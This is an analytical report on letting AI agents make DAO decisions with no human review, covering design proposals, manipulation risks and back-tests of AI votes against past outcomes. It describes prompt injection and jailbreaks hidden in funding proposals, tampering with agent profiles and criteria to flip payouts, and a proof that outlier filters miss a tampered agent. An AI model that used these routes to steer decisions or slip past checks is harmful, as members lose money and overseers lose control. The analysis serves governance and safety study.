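# Governance by AI agents with no human review: the case for and against

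## What it means to let AI decide with no human review

Governance by AI agents with no human review means that an organisation lets AI agents make its collective decisions and acts on them before any person has checked them. These are decisions that members or officials would otherwise make together, such as which projects to fund, which rules to change or which bid to accept. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that gathers information, decides and acts with little or no step-by-step instruction. Supporters expect faster and more consistent decisions, and many more of them. Critics expect that nobody will be accountable for the decisions, that outsiders will be able to trick the agents, and that members will no longer regard the outcomes as their own.

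Much of the writing on the idea concerns decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that holds money and makes decisions through votes and programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly and none can rewrite alone. The programs, called smart contracts, carry out their rules automatically, for instance by paying out when a vote passes. Members hold tokens, which they can buy and sell, and each member's vote usually counts in proportion to the tokens they hold (token-weighted voting). Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies, with token holders in place of shareholders.

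### One proposal, from forum post to payment

Gitcoin is a DAO that funds open-source software and other public goods. In a forum post, it asked for $1,053,469 from the common treasury, in two instalments, to cover its running costs from January to December 2026. The post included a strategy for the year, which members could question.

An off-chain vote followed, which is a poll on an ordinary website that is cheap to run and moves no money by itself. Goverland (2026), an app that tracks DAO votes, dates the proposal to 11 February and shows 2.1 million of Gitcoin's tokens in favour, about 53 tokens against and 1 million abstaining. The vote met the quorum, the minimum voting power that has to take part, of about 2.5 million tokens only because abstentions counted towards it.

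The binding vote took place on the blockchain. Its entry on the DAO voting website Tally, *REVOTE* (2026), shows a proposal of 17 March to release the first tranche. Members cast 3.17 million tokens in favour and 0.23 of a token against, and abstained with another million. The proposal, which Tally marks "Executed", contained the instruction to transfer the tokens, so no treasurer had to approve the payment afterwards.

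Some DAOs put a pause between the vote and the payment. Under the *Voting Period Bulletin* (2026) of ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, submitting a spending proposal requires 100,000 tokens of voting power. Voting lasts about seven days and requires a quorum of 1 million tokens and 50% approval. The proposal then waits in a queue for at least two days, during which a small Security Council can cancel it if it is malicious, but the council has no wider power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a pause protects the treasury only if someone spots the problem in time and has the authority to act on it.

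AI agents could take over part of almost every step. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), they can draft proposals and submit them to the blockchain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a tool, AgentDAO, that turns a plain-language request into the instruction a smart contract needs. While members debate, language models can summarise a proposal, recommend a vote to each kind of stakeholder, and flag code that doesn't match the proposal's text. Agents can also vote. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) lists several projects built for this, including Governatooorr, an AI delegate to which members can lend their voting power.

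The smart contract already handles payment without AI, so in a DAO with no pause after the vote, voting is the last point at which a person has to look at a proposal. If agents vote instead, no person has to do so then.

### Four ways to divide the decision

People use "AI governance" for arrangements that differ a great deal in who has the last word. Applied to Gitcoin's budget request, four of them would work like this:

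| Arrangement | What happens to the request | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An agent analyses the request and recommends a vote; members vote | No decision |
| Approval | Agents decide to fund it; the payment waits until people confirm | No payment |
| Veto | Agents decide to fund it; the payment goes out after a set wait unless a person cancels it | Payment |
| Final decision | Agents decide to fund it and the smart contract pays | Payment |

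The right-hand column matters most. Approval and veto both let a person stop a bad decision, but if nobody is available to review payments, an approval system makes none of them while a veto system makes them all. ENS DAO's Security Council can already veto decisions made by human voters, and the same arrangement could be used for votes by AI agents.

Human review means that a person with the power to change or stop a decision actually looks at it before it takes effect. If a council can veto an AI's decisions but never reads them, those decisions are in effect final. Much the same is true if an official has to approve the AI's recommendations but confirms every one unread.

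*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts blockchain agents by the authority they hold. Some only read and analyse data, others prepare transactions for somebody else to sign, and the most powerful sign transactions on their own. Signing a transaction moves the money, so an agent that holds the signing key needs nobody's permission unless a program or a second key limits it.

The dispute is about letting AI agents make the final decision. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes a DAO that moves towards this in stages, until AI agents speaking for stakeholder groups decide "without requiring human input at runtime". Runtime is when the system handles actual decisions, after people have designed it and set its rules. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small project called Ailve DAO, in which an AI agent analyses proposals, votes on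 them and can pay out funds.

"No human review" therefore means only that no person reviews a decision before it takes effect. People may still write the rules beforehand, such as the criteria for a good proposal, the weight of each criterion, and a cap on spending. They may also hear appeals and reconsider decisions afterward.

Both of those human roles can shrink in practice. If the agents may also decide proposals to amend the rules, people write only the first version. Appeals are limited because, as Algithami stresses, nobody can reverse a completed payment on the blockchain. A successful appeal could lead to little more than a new payment or a request that the recipient return the old one. Gitcoin's two tranches would help, because a person who upheld a complaint about the first could hold back the second.

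### What is wrong with voting by people

The proposal to let agents decide responds to a real problem, which is that people tire of making frequent decisions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which most DAOs run, wrote in January 2026 that people who have to make decisions every week take part eagerly for a month and then lose the will even to stay informed (quoted in The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). He wants AI to support human judgement, not to make the final decisions.

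Turnout figures support his claim. Madhwal and colleagues collected data on 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals came to about 4.3% of all tokens. An earlier analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, which Balietti and colleagues cite, put average participation at 6.3%, against 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. Other studies report higher numbers. Jansen and Verdot cite one that found 20% to 30% of token holders voting on critical proposals, which is still well below the corporate figure. The figures differ partly because some studies measure the share of tokens and others the share of holders.

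Most of the votes cast come from a few voters. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of delegated voting power and the ten largest together controlled about 98%. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs for which they could calculate this, though passing a proposal also requires a majority. The data cover only on-chain voting and count blockchain addresses, several of which may belong to one person. Cong and colleagues measured concentration differently and found a similar pattern. Voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power.

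Token weighting can defeat a proposal that most voters support. In September 2026 a request for 103,000 ada (the currency of the Cardano blockchain) from Cardano's treasury failed with 129 elected representatives in favour and five against. The yes votes carried 65.2% of the representatives' voting power, and a withdrawal needs 67%, according to DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*. The five opponents held very little voting power, and most of the shortfall was voting power that backed neither side.

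Concentrated voting power can also cost members money. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled. Balietti and colleagues report that much of the community saw this as an attack, though the proposal passed by an ordinary vote.

DAOs have tried to raise participation by letting members delegate their votes. ENS DAO pays for delegation. It approved avsa.eth's request, *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, which moved 90,000 ENS tokens and 5 ether into a three-month scheme that started in July 2026. But delegation also lets a few delegates hold so much voting power, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) concludes that in its current form it often makes inequality worse.

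The third complaint is that proposals are too long and too technical for most members to read. There is less evidence for this one, because vote records don't show who read the proposals. Jansen and Verdot cite research that lists complexity and mental effort as causes of low turnout. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin makes the broader point that members face thousands of decisions across many fields, and that most people lack the time or expertise for even one field.

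AI agents would help with some of these problems more than others. An agent can read every page and vote every week. But if votes are still weighted by tokens, the owner with 42% of the tokens will still control 42% of the vote.

### Three arguments for final decision

Jansen and Verdot's reasons for letting agents decide include speed, consistency and scale. Each reason can be laid out as a series of premises, one of which could be tested with evidence.

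The argument that dropping human review saves time has three premises. First, some decisions lose value while a group waits. Gitcoin, for example, was almost eleven weeks into its budget year when the March proposal went up. Second, much of the waiting comes from people who have to read, vote and check. Third, their checking stops few mistakes that the agents would otherwise make. If all three are true, an organisation that drops human review gains time and loses little. Researchers could test the third premise by looking at decisions that took effect without a check and asking what losses a check would have prevented.

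The argument from consistency holds that AI agents treat applicants more fairly than voters do. It starts from the premise that similar proposals deserve similar answers. When people vote, the answer depends on who turns up that week and what they stand to gain, whereas agents that apply the same written criteria are said to give the same answer to the same case. This claim about agents is easy to test by submitting one proposal several times, or in several wordings. The agents may fail, since Algithami notes that language models can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Because a rule that approves every proposal is also consistent, a test should also check whether the answers are good.

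The argument from scale addresses low turnout most directly. A large organisation faces more decisions than its members can study, so many decisions fall to the few who do study them, or to nobody. Agents would bring more members' interests into more decisions if each could study every decision and vote as its member would have, using an agent profile, which describes that person's or group's interests and values. Whether agents can vote this way needs to be tested by comparing their votes with those of the people they represent. Balietti and colleagues raise a problem that a single comparison would miss, which is that members who trust their agents may stop paying attention, leaving nobody to update their profiles when their circumstances change.

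### Three arguments against

Opponents begin with accountability, which means that someone has to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. (1) An organisation should not bind people by decisions for which nobody is accountable. (2) An AI agent cannot bear consequences because it has no money of its own to lose and no career to damage. (3) Where no person reviewed the decision, the agent's developer, its operator and the members who wrote the rules can each blame another, leaving the injured party with nobody to hold accountable. Opponents conclude that organisations should not let agents' decisions stand unreviewed. Premise (1) is a moral claim, but premise (3) can be tested by looking at cases where an automated decision harmed someone and checking whether anyone explained it, put it right and paid for the harm.

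An agent that awards money has to read what applicants send, and applicants can write text that manipulates its decision. For example, they can hide an instruction in a proposal, a technique known as prompt injection. The money gives them a reason to try, and if no one reviews decisions before payment, the agent will pay whoever tricks it. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* quotes a post in which Buterin warns that if an AI allocates funding, people will plant a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. He would prefer an open market of competing models, with human juries to spot-check them. The claim that applicants can manipulate an agent's decision can be tested by measuring how often such attacks succeed against a defended agent. A fair test would compare that rate with how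 often people manipulate human votes, since Humpy needed no AI to exploit Compound.

The last argument is that AI agents would lack legitimacy, the right to decide for a group. It has three premises: (1) an organisation depends on members accepting decisions that went against them; (2) members accept such decisions partly because they, or people they chose, took part in making them; and (3) giving AI agents the final decision removes that participation. It follows that members will be less willing to accept such decisions, and in a DAO dissatisfied members can sell their tokens and leave. An experiment can test premise (2) by telling people that an AI system or a human body made the same decision and asking whether they accept it. This would measure perceived legitimacy, the members' belief that the decision-maker has the right to decide. Theories of legitimacy disagree about whether AI agents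 actually have that right, and no survey of members can settle the question.

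## QOC DAO: a design in which AI agents speak for stakeholder groups

QOC DAO is Jansen and Verdot's plan for handing a DAO's decisions to AI agents in stages. It replaces the yes-or-no vote with scoring, which the agents eventually do on behalf of groups such as developers or users. Jansen and Verdot have tried the scoring on past votes of one organisation, PowerDAO, but they leave live use to later research.

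The QOC DAO paper criticizes ordinary votes partly because a tally doesn't explain the result. An applicant whose request fails by 60% to 40% doesn't learn whether voters disliked the idea, the budget or the timing, and so can't tell what to change. Scores on separate criteria would provide that information.

### How the scoring works

QOC stands for Question, Options and Criteria, a method from research on how designers record the reasons for their choices. In a DAO, the question is nearly always whether to support a proposal, and the options are Yes and No. The criteria are the standards for judging them, such as return on investment, technical feasibility, risk or fit with the DAO's mission.

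Each criterion carries a weight, above 0 and up to 100, for its importance. Participants score each option on each criterion from 0 (no support at all) to 100 (maximal support). A score for No expresses how well turning the proposal down would serve that criterion. The total for an option is

S(oₖ) = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ × ēₖⱼ

where oₖ is the option, w̄ⱼ is the mean of the weights that participants give criterion j, and ēₖⱼ is the mean of their scores for the option on that criterion. In words: multiply each criterion's average score by its weight, add up the products, and choose the option with the higher total. If the weights sum to 100, totals run from 0 to 10,000.

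To save work, a DAO can choose its criteria and weights once and reuse them for every proposal. Participants then only have to fill in the scores, and after each decision the system publishes a report with the average score on each criterion.

The formula adds up the weighted scores, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another. With weights of 50, 30 and 20, a proposal that scores 80, 80 and 0 still gets 6,400 points out of 10,000, even if the zero is for security. A DAO that wants certain failings to disqualify a proposal would need a separate rule.

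### From human scores to decisions by agents

Jansen and Verdot would introduce the design in three steps. In step 1, people do the scoring, and each person's scores count in proportion to their tokens or reputation.

In step 2, agents take over the scoring. The system identifies the groups a proposal concerns, such as community members, experts or affected users, and creates one or more agents with a matching profile for each group. Each agent then scores both options using the proposal's documents, earlier proposals and blockchain data. Members see the combined recommendation and make the decision themselves.

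Step 3 removes only the members' decision. The option with the higher total becomes the DAO's decision, and nobody reviews, changes or approves it first.

Jansen and Verdot expect step 3 to bring speed and scale, make governance "unbiased", and rule out collusion between voters. They think it would be most useful where decisions are urgent or few people take part. The claim about bias is hard to accept as it stands, because an agent that speaks for developers is supposed to favour what developers want. The system can be fair only if someone has chosen the right groups and described them accurately.

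The case for going beyond step 2 is also weaker than the case for reaching it. Jansen and Verdot cite a study of KlimaDAO by Chen and colleagues, whose simulations suggested that AI recommendations could raise turnout by around 40%, with people still casting the votes. If better advice did raise turnout, a DAO would have less reason to stop asking people to vote.

In their review of earlier work, Jansen and Verdot themselves warn that fully AI-driven DAOs need a degree of trust in AI that does not yet exist, and that an AI might pursue the wrong measure of success. The open questions they list in their conclusion include trust, accountability, control, and the legitimacy of decisions made without direct human deliberation. They write that accountability remains with the community in step 2 because members make the final decision, but in step 3 members no longer make it. Applicants still get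 a report of the scores, but the report does not provide a way to correct mistakes or compensate anyone harmed by them.

### One proposal and five agents

To see who holds power in this design, suppose someone asks a DAO for money to build a mobile wallet. The DAO judges the proposal on three criteria: ecosystem benefit (weight 50), technical feasibility (30) and financial sustainability (20). Five agents score it, each on behalf of a different stakeholder group. To keep the table short, assume an agent's score for No is always 100 minus its score for Yes.

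| Agent speaks for | Benefit (50) | Feasibility (30) | Sustainability (20) | Agent's total for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 70 | 60 | 40 | 6,100 |
| Users | 80 | 60 | 50 | 6,800 |
| Long-term token holders | 40 | 50 | 20 | 3,900 |
| Node operators | 40 | 30 | 30 | 3,500 |
| Teams with existing grants | 30 | 40 | 30 | 3,300 |
| Mean | 52 | 48 | 34 | 4,720 |

Yes gets 50 × 52 + 30 × 48 + 20 × 34 = 4,720 points and No gets the remaining 5,280, so the DAO rejects the proposal.

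Suppose someone rewrites the token holders' profile. In the old version, these members want the treasury to last ten years and prefer projects that earn back their cost. In the new version, they want the network to grow quickly and regard spending that attracts users as an investment. Both versions plausibly describe long-term token holders. The new profile changes the agent's scores from 40, 50 and 20 to 70, 50 and 50.

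The mean for benefit rises to 58 and the mean for sustainability to 40, while feasibility stays at 48. Yes now gets 50 × 58 + 30 × 48 + 20 × 40 = 5,140 points against 4,860 for No, so the DAO pays. The proposal, the weights, the formula and the other four agents have not changed.

Only testing would show how far a real language model would shift its scores after such an edit. But the edit need not have a large effect to pass the proposal. The new profile produces a total of 6,000 from the token holders' agent, and given the other four agents' scores, any total above 5,300 is enough.

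### Who writes the profiles

Jansen and Verdot let people write profiles by hand or have the system learn them from earlier proposals and community discussions. A person who writes a profile alone has a great deal of influence over how the group's agent votes. If the system learns the profile from past discussions, the members who posted most will have shaped it most, and an applicant could post in the forum for months to influence it before asking for money.

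Editing a profile is only one way to change the result. In the example, each of these changes would also have turned the rejection into an approval:

- Leave out the teams with existing grants, on the ground that they compete for the same money. The mean of the other four agents is 5,075.
- Create a second agent for users with the same scores as the first, which the design permits because a group may have more than one. The mean of the six agents is 5,067.
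- Drop financial sustainability as a criterion and scale the other two weights up to 62.5 and 37.5. Yes then gets 5,050.

None of these choices would look like fraud, because a committee could defend each of them in good faith. Whoever controls the set-up could guess how the agents will score and choose accordingly. Alqithami warns more generally that agent voting may concentrate influence among those who control sophisticated agent systems, and that one party may pose as many different ones.

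Members could approve the profiles, groups and weights by vote. If voting power depends on token holdings, though, large holders regain much of the power they lost in step 3. Giving each group control over its own profile avoids this, but someone still has to decide who belongs to each group.

A reasonable defence of the design is that people who cannot study fifty proposals a year may manage to study five profiles, and could do so before anyone knows which proposals will come up. For that to work, the DAO would have to treat a change to a profile as seriously as a change to its rules, with notice, a vote and a ban on edits while a proposal is pending. Nathan Schneider doubts that AI saves as much human effort as people hope. He writes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that it probably just moves the effort from running the process to managing the bots. Even if the profiles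 are written honestly and carefully, the agents might not vote as the people they represent would have.

### What an outlier filter can catch

Jansen and Verdot's main statistical protection against manipulation is an outlier filter. It flags any score that is too many standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average, and the DAO can then exclude it. Jansen and Verdot describe the filter for the human voters of step 1 and do not set a threshold. If a DAO applied it to a handful of agents with a threshold of two standard deviations, a common choice, it could fail completely.

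An extreme score pulls the average towards itself and increases the standard deviation, so it looks less extreme than it is. With few scores, this effect puts a hard limit on how far from the average any one of them can appear.

Suppose that n agents score a criterion and one score lies a distance D from the mean. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so the deviations of the other n − 1 scores must add up to D in the opposite direction. Their squares add up to the least when they share this distance equally, each lying D/(n − 1) from the mean, and the sum is then D²/(n − 1). All the squared deviations together therefore come to at least

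D² + D²/(n − 1) = nD²/(n − 1).

The sample variance is this sum divided by n − 1, and the sample standard deviation s is its square root. So s is at least D√n/(n − 1), which means that

D/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

With five agents, no score can be more than 4/√5, or about 1.79, standard deviations from the mean. A filter that flags scores more than two standard deviations from the mean can therefore never flag a lone tampered agent. If four agents score 0 and the fifth scores 100, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 44.7, so the fifth score is only 1.79 standard deviations away. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the variance, which raises the limit to exactly 2, but the filter only flags scores above 2.

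A threshold of two standard deviations requires at least six agents, because with six a score can be at most 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, and a threshold of three requires at least eleven. Even with six agents, the filter works only if the standard deviation of the five honest scores is less than about 9% of the gap between their average and the tampered score. If that gap is 50 points, the standard deviation has to be below about 4.7 points, but the agents' scores for ecosystem benefit in the example ranged from 30 to 80.

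A lower threshold would not have flagged the rewritten profile either, because its new score of 70 for benefit is about 0.55 standard deviations from the mean and equals the developers' score. Replacing means with medians, a common remedy for outliers, would make the problem worse here. The five groups are split, so the rewritten profile moves the median score for benefit from 40 to 70 and raises the total for Yes from 4,100 to 5,800.

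Adding agents helps against a single tampered agent but much less against several. If nine out of ten agents score 80 and one scores 0, the low score is 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the two-deviation filter flags it. If two agents score 0 and eight score 80, the mean falls from 72 to 64, the standard deviation rises from 25.3 to 33.7, and the two low scores are only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter misses both. Once a fifth of the agents give the same false score, the filter cannot flag any of them, however many agents there are.

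The filter can also remove honest scores. Suppose ten of eleven agents score a proposal at 70, while the node operators' agent gives it 10 because the change would put node operators out of business. That score is 3.02 standard deviations from the mean, so even a cautious filter would discard it. When every agent speaks for a different group, disagreement may be what the DAO needs to know about, and a filter that uses only the scores cannot distinguish a harmed minority from a tampered profile.

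### Whether openness makes up for it

Supporters can reply that the design makes tampering easier to detect than an ordinary vote does. Members can't inspect the reasons of a holder who votes Yes with 42% of the voting power, but they can read an agent's profile if the DAO publishes it. They can then compare the old and new versions, run the agent on both, and see whether the edit changed the result. They can also see that the token holders' agent now scores sustainability at 50 instead of 20.

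The reply is good, but it depends on publishing more than Jansen and Verdot's report contains. Their report gives the combined score for each criterion, so members would see 58, 48 and 40 but couldn't tell that one agent had changed. They would need each agent's scores, every earlier version of its profile, and the exact model the DAO used, since a newer model might score differently for unrelated reasons.

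Somebody also has to check for suspicious edits, and low attention is the problem that led people to propose agents. Checking does ask less of members than voting, since it doesn't need a quorum and one person who finds a suspicious edit can alert everybody else. But if the payment goes out as soon as the agents decide, the alert comes too late to stop it.

Cybergov, an AI voter on Polkadot, already publishes most of this material. Polkadot is a blockchain whose token holders vote on spending from a shared treasury. Karim proposed Cybergov as an experiment in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* and offered to run it without pay. Cybergov consists of three AI agents with published profiles. Balthazar prioritises Polkadot's growth and market position, Caspar a healthy treasury and active developers, and Melchior security and decentralisation. All three receive the same information. Cybergov votes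 for or against a proposal only if at least two of them agree, and otherwise abstains.

In *Cybergov V0*, Karim describes how the system operates. A program checks for new proposals every hour, and the models run on public GitHub servers that Karim does not control. For every vote, the system records a hash, a short fingerprint of the decision's input and output files. If anyone alters the files, they no longer match the hash. Karim acknowledges that the operator could still feed the models false information, but not without leaving evidence. Anyone can ask for a new vote in a public forum or suggest changes to the agents' instructions.

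The published reasoning does show the agents applying their profiles. In one test, all three agents abstained on a proposal called *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. Balthazar explained that its priority was Polkadot's competitive advantage and that the proposal had too little detail for it to judge the strategic value. Because the explanation states this priority, a member who disagrees with it can object to it specifically.

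Published judgements can still be wrong. Karim hopes that three models will do better than one, based on the reasoning behind juries. If each model is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. At 60% each, a majority of three would be right 64.8% of the time. But Cybergov's agents read the same brief, so one misleading claim in a proposal can lead all of them into the same error. Karim also notes that this version judges whether a proposal looks good, not whether the applicants are likely to deliver. When applying, Karim expected that some applicants would word their proposals to manipulate the models, and had not yet decided what to do about it.

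### How much of this is live

Cybergov runs without human intervention from fetching a proposal to posting its vote, so its votes get no human review. It is a delegate that casts voting power lent to it by the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot. The final outcome still depends on people, because human voters can outvote it.

Other AI delegates work in much the same way. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* describes an agent that appears first in the list of delegates in every DAO on the company's platform. Members can delegate their votes to it, and it votes automatically before the deadline. According to DeGov's *Agent Voting*, it bases its vote partly on reactions to the proposal on the social network X. Those reactions give it some information about members' opinions, but anyone with enough fake accounts could use them to influence its vote. Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*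 describes another agent, GoverNoun, as already live on Ethereum.

Such projects appear to be rare. Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Web3 × AI Agents*, classified 855 blockchain projects with AI agents, using data up to 1 September 2026. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, DAOs, voting or proposals, and 44 did so in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. The researchers read those 44 and found that 23 meant only that holders of the project's token may vote, 11 were about rules for controlling agents, and 10 described agents that take part in governing. These 10 included Governatooorr, an "AI politicians" project and a company with an agent as its "CEO".

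The tokens of those 10 projects were worth $1.39 billion, but nearly all of that was from Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain whose description refers only vaguely to organisations run by agents. The other nine were worth $50.0 million, about 0.3% of the value of all the classified projects. The count relies on projects' own descriptions, so some of the 10 may do less than they advertise, and it leaves out delegates that have no token of their own. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents in governance remain "largely a blueprint".

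Developers have begun to draft common rules for group decisions that include AI agents. On 14 October 2026, Ethereum's standards repository added a draft called ERC-8436, the Agent Collective Decision Framework. As EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports, it covers decisions by authorised groups of AI agents, people or smart contracts and includes procedures for voting and appeals. Two registries would record the group's policies, the issues before it, the ballots and the results. The draft is still open for discussion and has not been adopted as a standard.

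A separate smart contract, not the registries, would have to read the result and act on it, for instance by making a payment. A DAO could write a veto period into that contract to allow human review, or it could have the contract pay immediately. The appeals procedure does not guarantee a human hearing either if a group is free to let agents decide appeals.

A standard way to record ballots would also leave each group to decide which agents may vote. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent identities, illustrates the difficulty. Shen and colleagues found that people had registered 530,266 agents under it by September 2026, but registration is open to all and so cheap that many entries seem to exist only to inflate the numbers. The feedback meant to show which agents deserve trust came from only 21,872 addresses, and on the Gnosis blockchain a single address had written all of it. A DAO that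 admitted agents based on such records could admit the same person many times, and in the wallet example one extra agent was enough to change the result.

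## Testing AI decisions against past votes: PowerDAO and DAO-AI

AI agents vote in few organisations, so most of the evidence on how well they would decide comes from back-tests. In a back-test, researchers run a system on proposals that members have already voted on and count how often it reaches the same decision. Wrong answers in these tests lose no money, and DAOs suit the method because their proposals and votes are public.

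In the two main back-tests, the system that Jansen and Verdot built on their QOC method matched between half and two-thirds of PowerDAO's decisions, while an agent called DAO-AI matched 92.5% of the decisions of eight other DAOs. Neither figure means much unless we know how often these DAOs approve proposals, since a program that approves everything would also match most votes.

### The PowerDAO results

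Jansen and Verdot collected 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between 27 December 2023 and 12 September 2025. Three OpenAI models, which they call GPT-4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, then judged every proposal by scoring Yes and No on weighted criteria. The test shows whether the models reached the same decisions as PowerDAO, but not whether agents can represent groups of members, because Jansen and Verdot do not give the criteria, weights or any stakeholder profiles they used.

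| | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and DAO both approved | 56 | 32 | 24 |
| Model and DAO both rejected | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| Model approved, DAO rejected | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Model rejected, DAO approved | 14 | 38 | 46 |
| Agreement | 66.7% | 54.9% | 52.0% |

GPT-4-mini, the oldest model, agreed with the DAO most often. Of the 102 proposals, the members had approved 70 and GPT-4-mini approved 76. The newer models were much stricter, with GPT-5-mini approving 40 and GPT-5 only 27. GPT-5 rejected 46 proposals that the members had approved, and approved just three that they had rejected.

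Jansen and Verdot checked these differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements to test whether they lean in one direction. GPT-4-mini's split of 20 against 14 could easily be chance (p = 0.30), but chance does not plausibly explain the splits for the two newer models. Passing this test is only weak evidence in a model's favor, because it requires only that the model and the DAO approve about equally often, so a program that approved 70 proposals picked at random would also pass.

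The fall from 76 approvals to 27 weakens the argument that agents are consistent. An agent might give the same answer to the same proposal every time until its operator installs a newer model, and then refuse most of what it used to accept. If no person reviews the decisions, the new model could change a DAO's spending policy without a vote.

### Comparison with constant rules

A rule that approves every proposal shows what a system can score without reading anything. Jansen and Verdot don't make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their counts. PowerDAO approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so the rule agrees with it 68.6% of the time. All three models agreed with PowerDAO less often, though GPT-4-mini was only two votes behind the rule.

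Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model and the DAO decided independently, each approving as often as it did. GPT-4-mini approved 74.5% of the proposals and the DAO approved 68.6%. By chance, both would approve 0.745 × 0.686 = 51.1% of them and both would reject 0.255 × 0.314 = 8.0%, so pₑ is 59.1%. Kappa is then (0.667 − 0.591) / (1 − 0.591), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is "slight" for values up to 0.2.

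Jansen and Verdot also propose a cost formula for DAOs that fear bad spending more than missed opportunities. Each approval of a proposal that the DAO rejected adds 10 points, and each rejection of one that it approved adds 1. The model costs below are theirs, but the kappas and the rows for constant rules are this report's calculations from their table.

| Decision-maker | Agreement | Kappa | Cost |
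|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 68.6% | 0 | 320 |
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 0.18 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 0.18 | 76 |
| Reject everything | 31.4% | 0 | 70 |

GPT-5 has the lowest cost of the three models under the formula, and Jansen and Verdot suggest that its strictness may be preferable where wrong approvals are especially harmful. But rejecting every proposal would produce an even lower cost, and a DAO that did this would never fund anything. This suggests that the formula gives too little weight to the rejection of good projects.

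Jansen and Verdot concede that the 10-to-1 ratio is subjective, and the ranking depends on it. If a DAO considers a wrong approval r times as bad as a wrong rejection, GPT-5 gets 46 + 3r penalty points, GPT-4-mini 14 + 20r, approving everything 32r, and rejecting everything 70. GPT-5 has the lowest penalty when r is between about 1.9 and 8. At r = 5, for example, it gets 61 points, against 70 for rejecting everything. Rejecting everything has the lowest penalty when r is above 8, and approving everything does when r is below about 1.2.

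So the models could distinguish, to some extent, between proposals that members had approved and those they had rejected. GPT-5 approved 34% of the first group and 9% of the second, a wider gap than GPT-4-mini's 80% and 63%. GPT-5 may be a better judge with a stricter standard. A DAO could try to correct for that strictness by accepting proposals with a somewhat lower score for Yes, but Jansen and Verdot report only the models' decisions, so their paper doesn't show how well this would work.

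### DAO-AI and eight larger DAOs

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, on 3,383 proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Their agent uses OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. Given a link to a proposal on the voting website Snapshot, it collects the text, similar past proposals, the forum discussion, the votes cast so far and market data. It then chooses the option it judges best for the organisation's long-term growth and writes a justification. Its instructions are to treat the running tally as one piece of information and to decide independently.

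The agent chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases. Human voters who had taken part in at least five votes chose it 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

That lead of 16 points shrinks on closer inspection. Capponi and colleagues also break the results down by type of proposal, according to whether it had two options or more and whether it involved a change to the service that the DAO runs:

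| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters matched outcome | Agent matched outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting the human column by the number of proposals gives 88.1%, only 4.4 points below the agent. The 76.6% figure is lower, most likely because it is an average over people, so someone who voted five times counts as much as someone who voted five hundred times.

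Matching the winning side is also a flawed measure of a voter's success. A member who opposes a proposal and loses has still done a voter's job by expressing a view. In a token-weighted vote, small holders will often lose to large ones however carefully they think. If a DAO replaced every member with an agent that was good at picking the winning side, its votes would become more unanimous, and it would lose the information in dissenting votes.

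The agent did much worse on close votes. In the 156 proposals where the winning option received no more than 60% of the voting power, it matched the outcome 54.2% of the time. It matched 58.1% of the close votes with two options, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and 42.1% of those with more than two.

Capponi and colleagues tested whether the agent was simply following the tally by running it again as if voting had just opened. It received the proposal's text, the proposer's reputation and comparable past proposals, but no discussion or votes. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes and chose differently from the full version on only 134 proposals, so the result doesn't depend on copying other voters. This run is also a better test because the full version uses market data from three days on either side of the vote, which could include price movements that no voter could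 have known about.

### The price test

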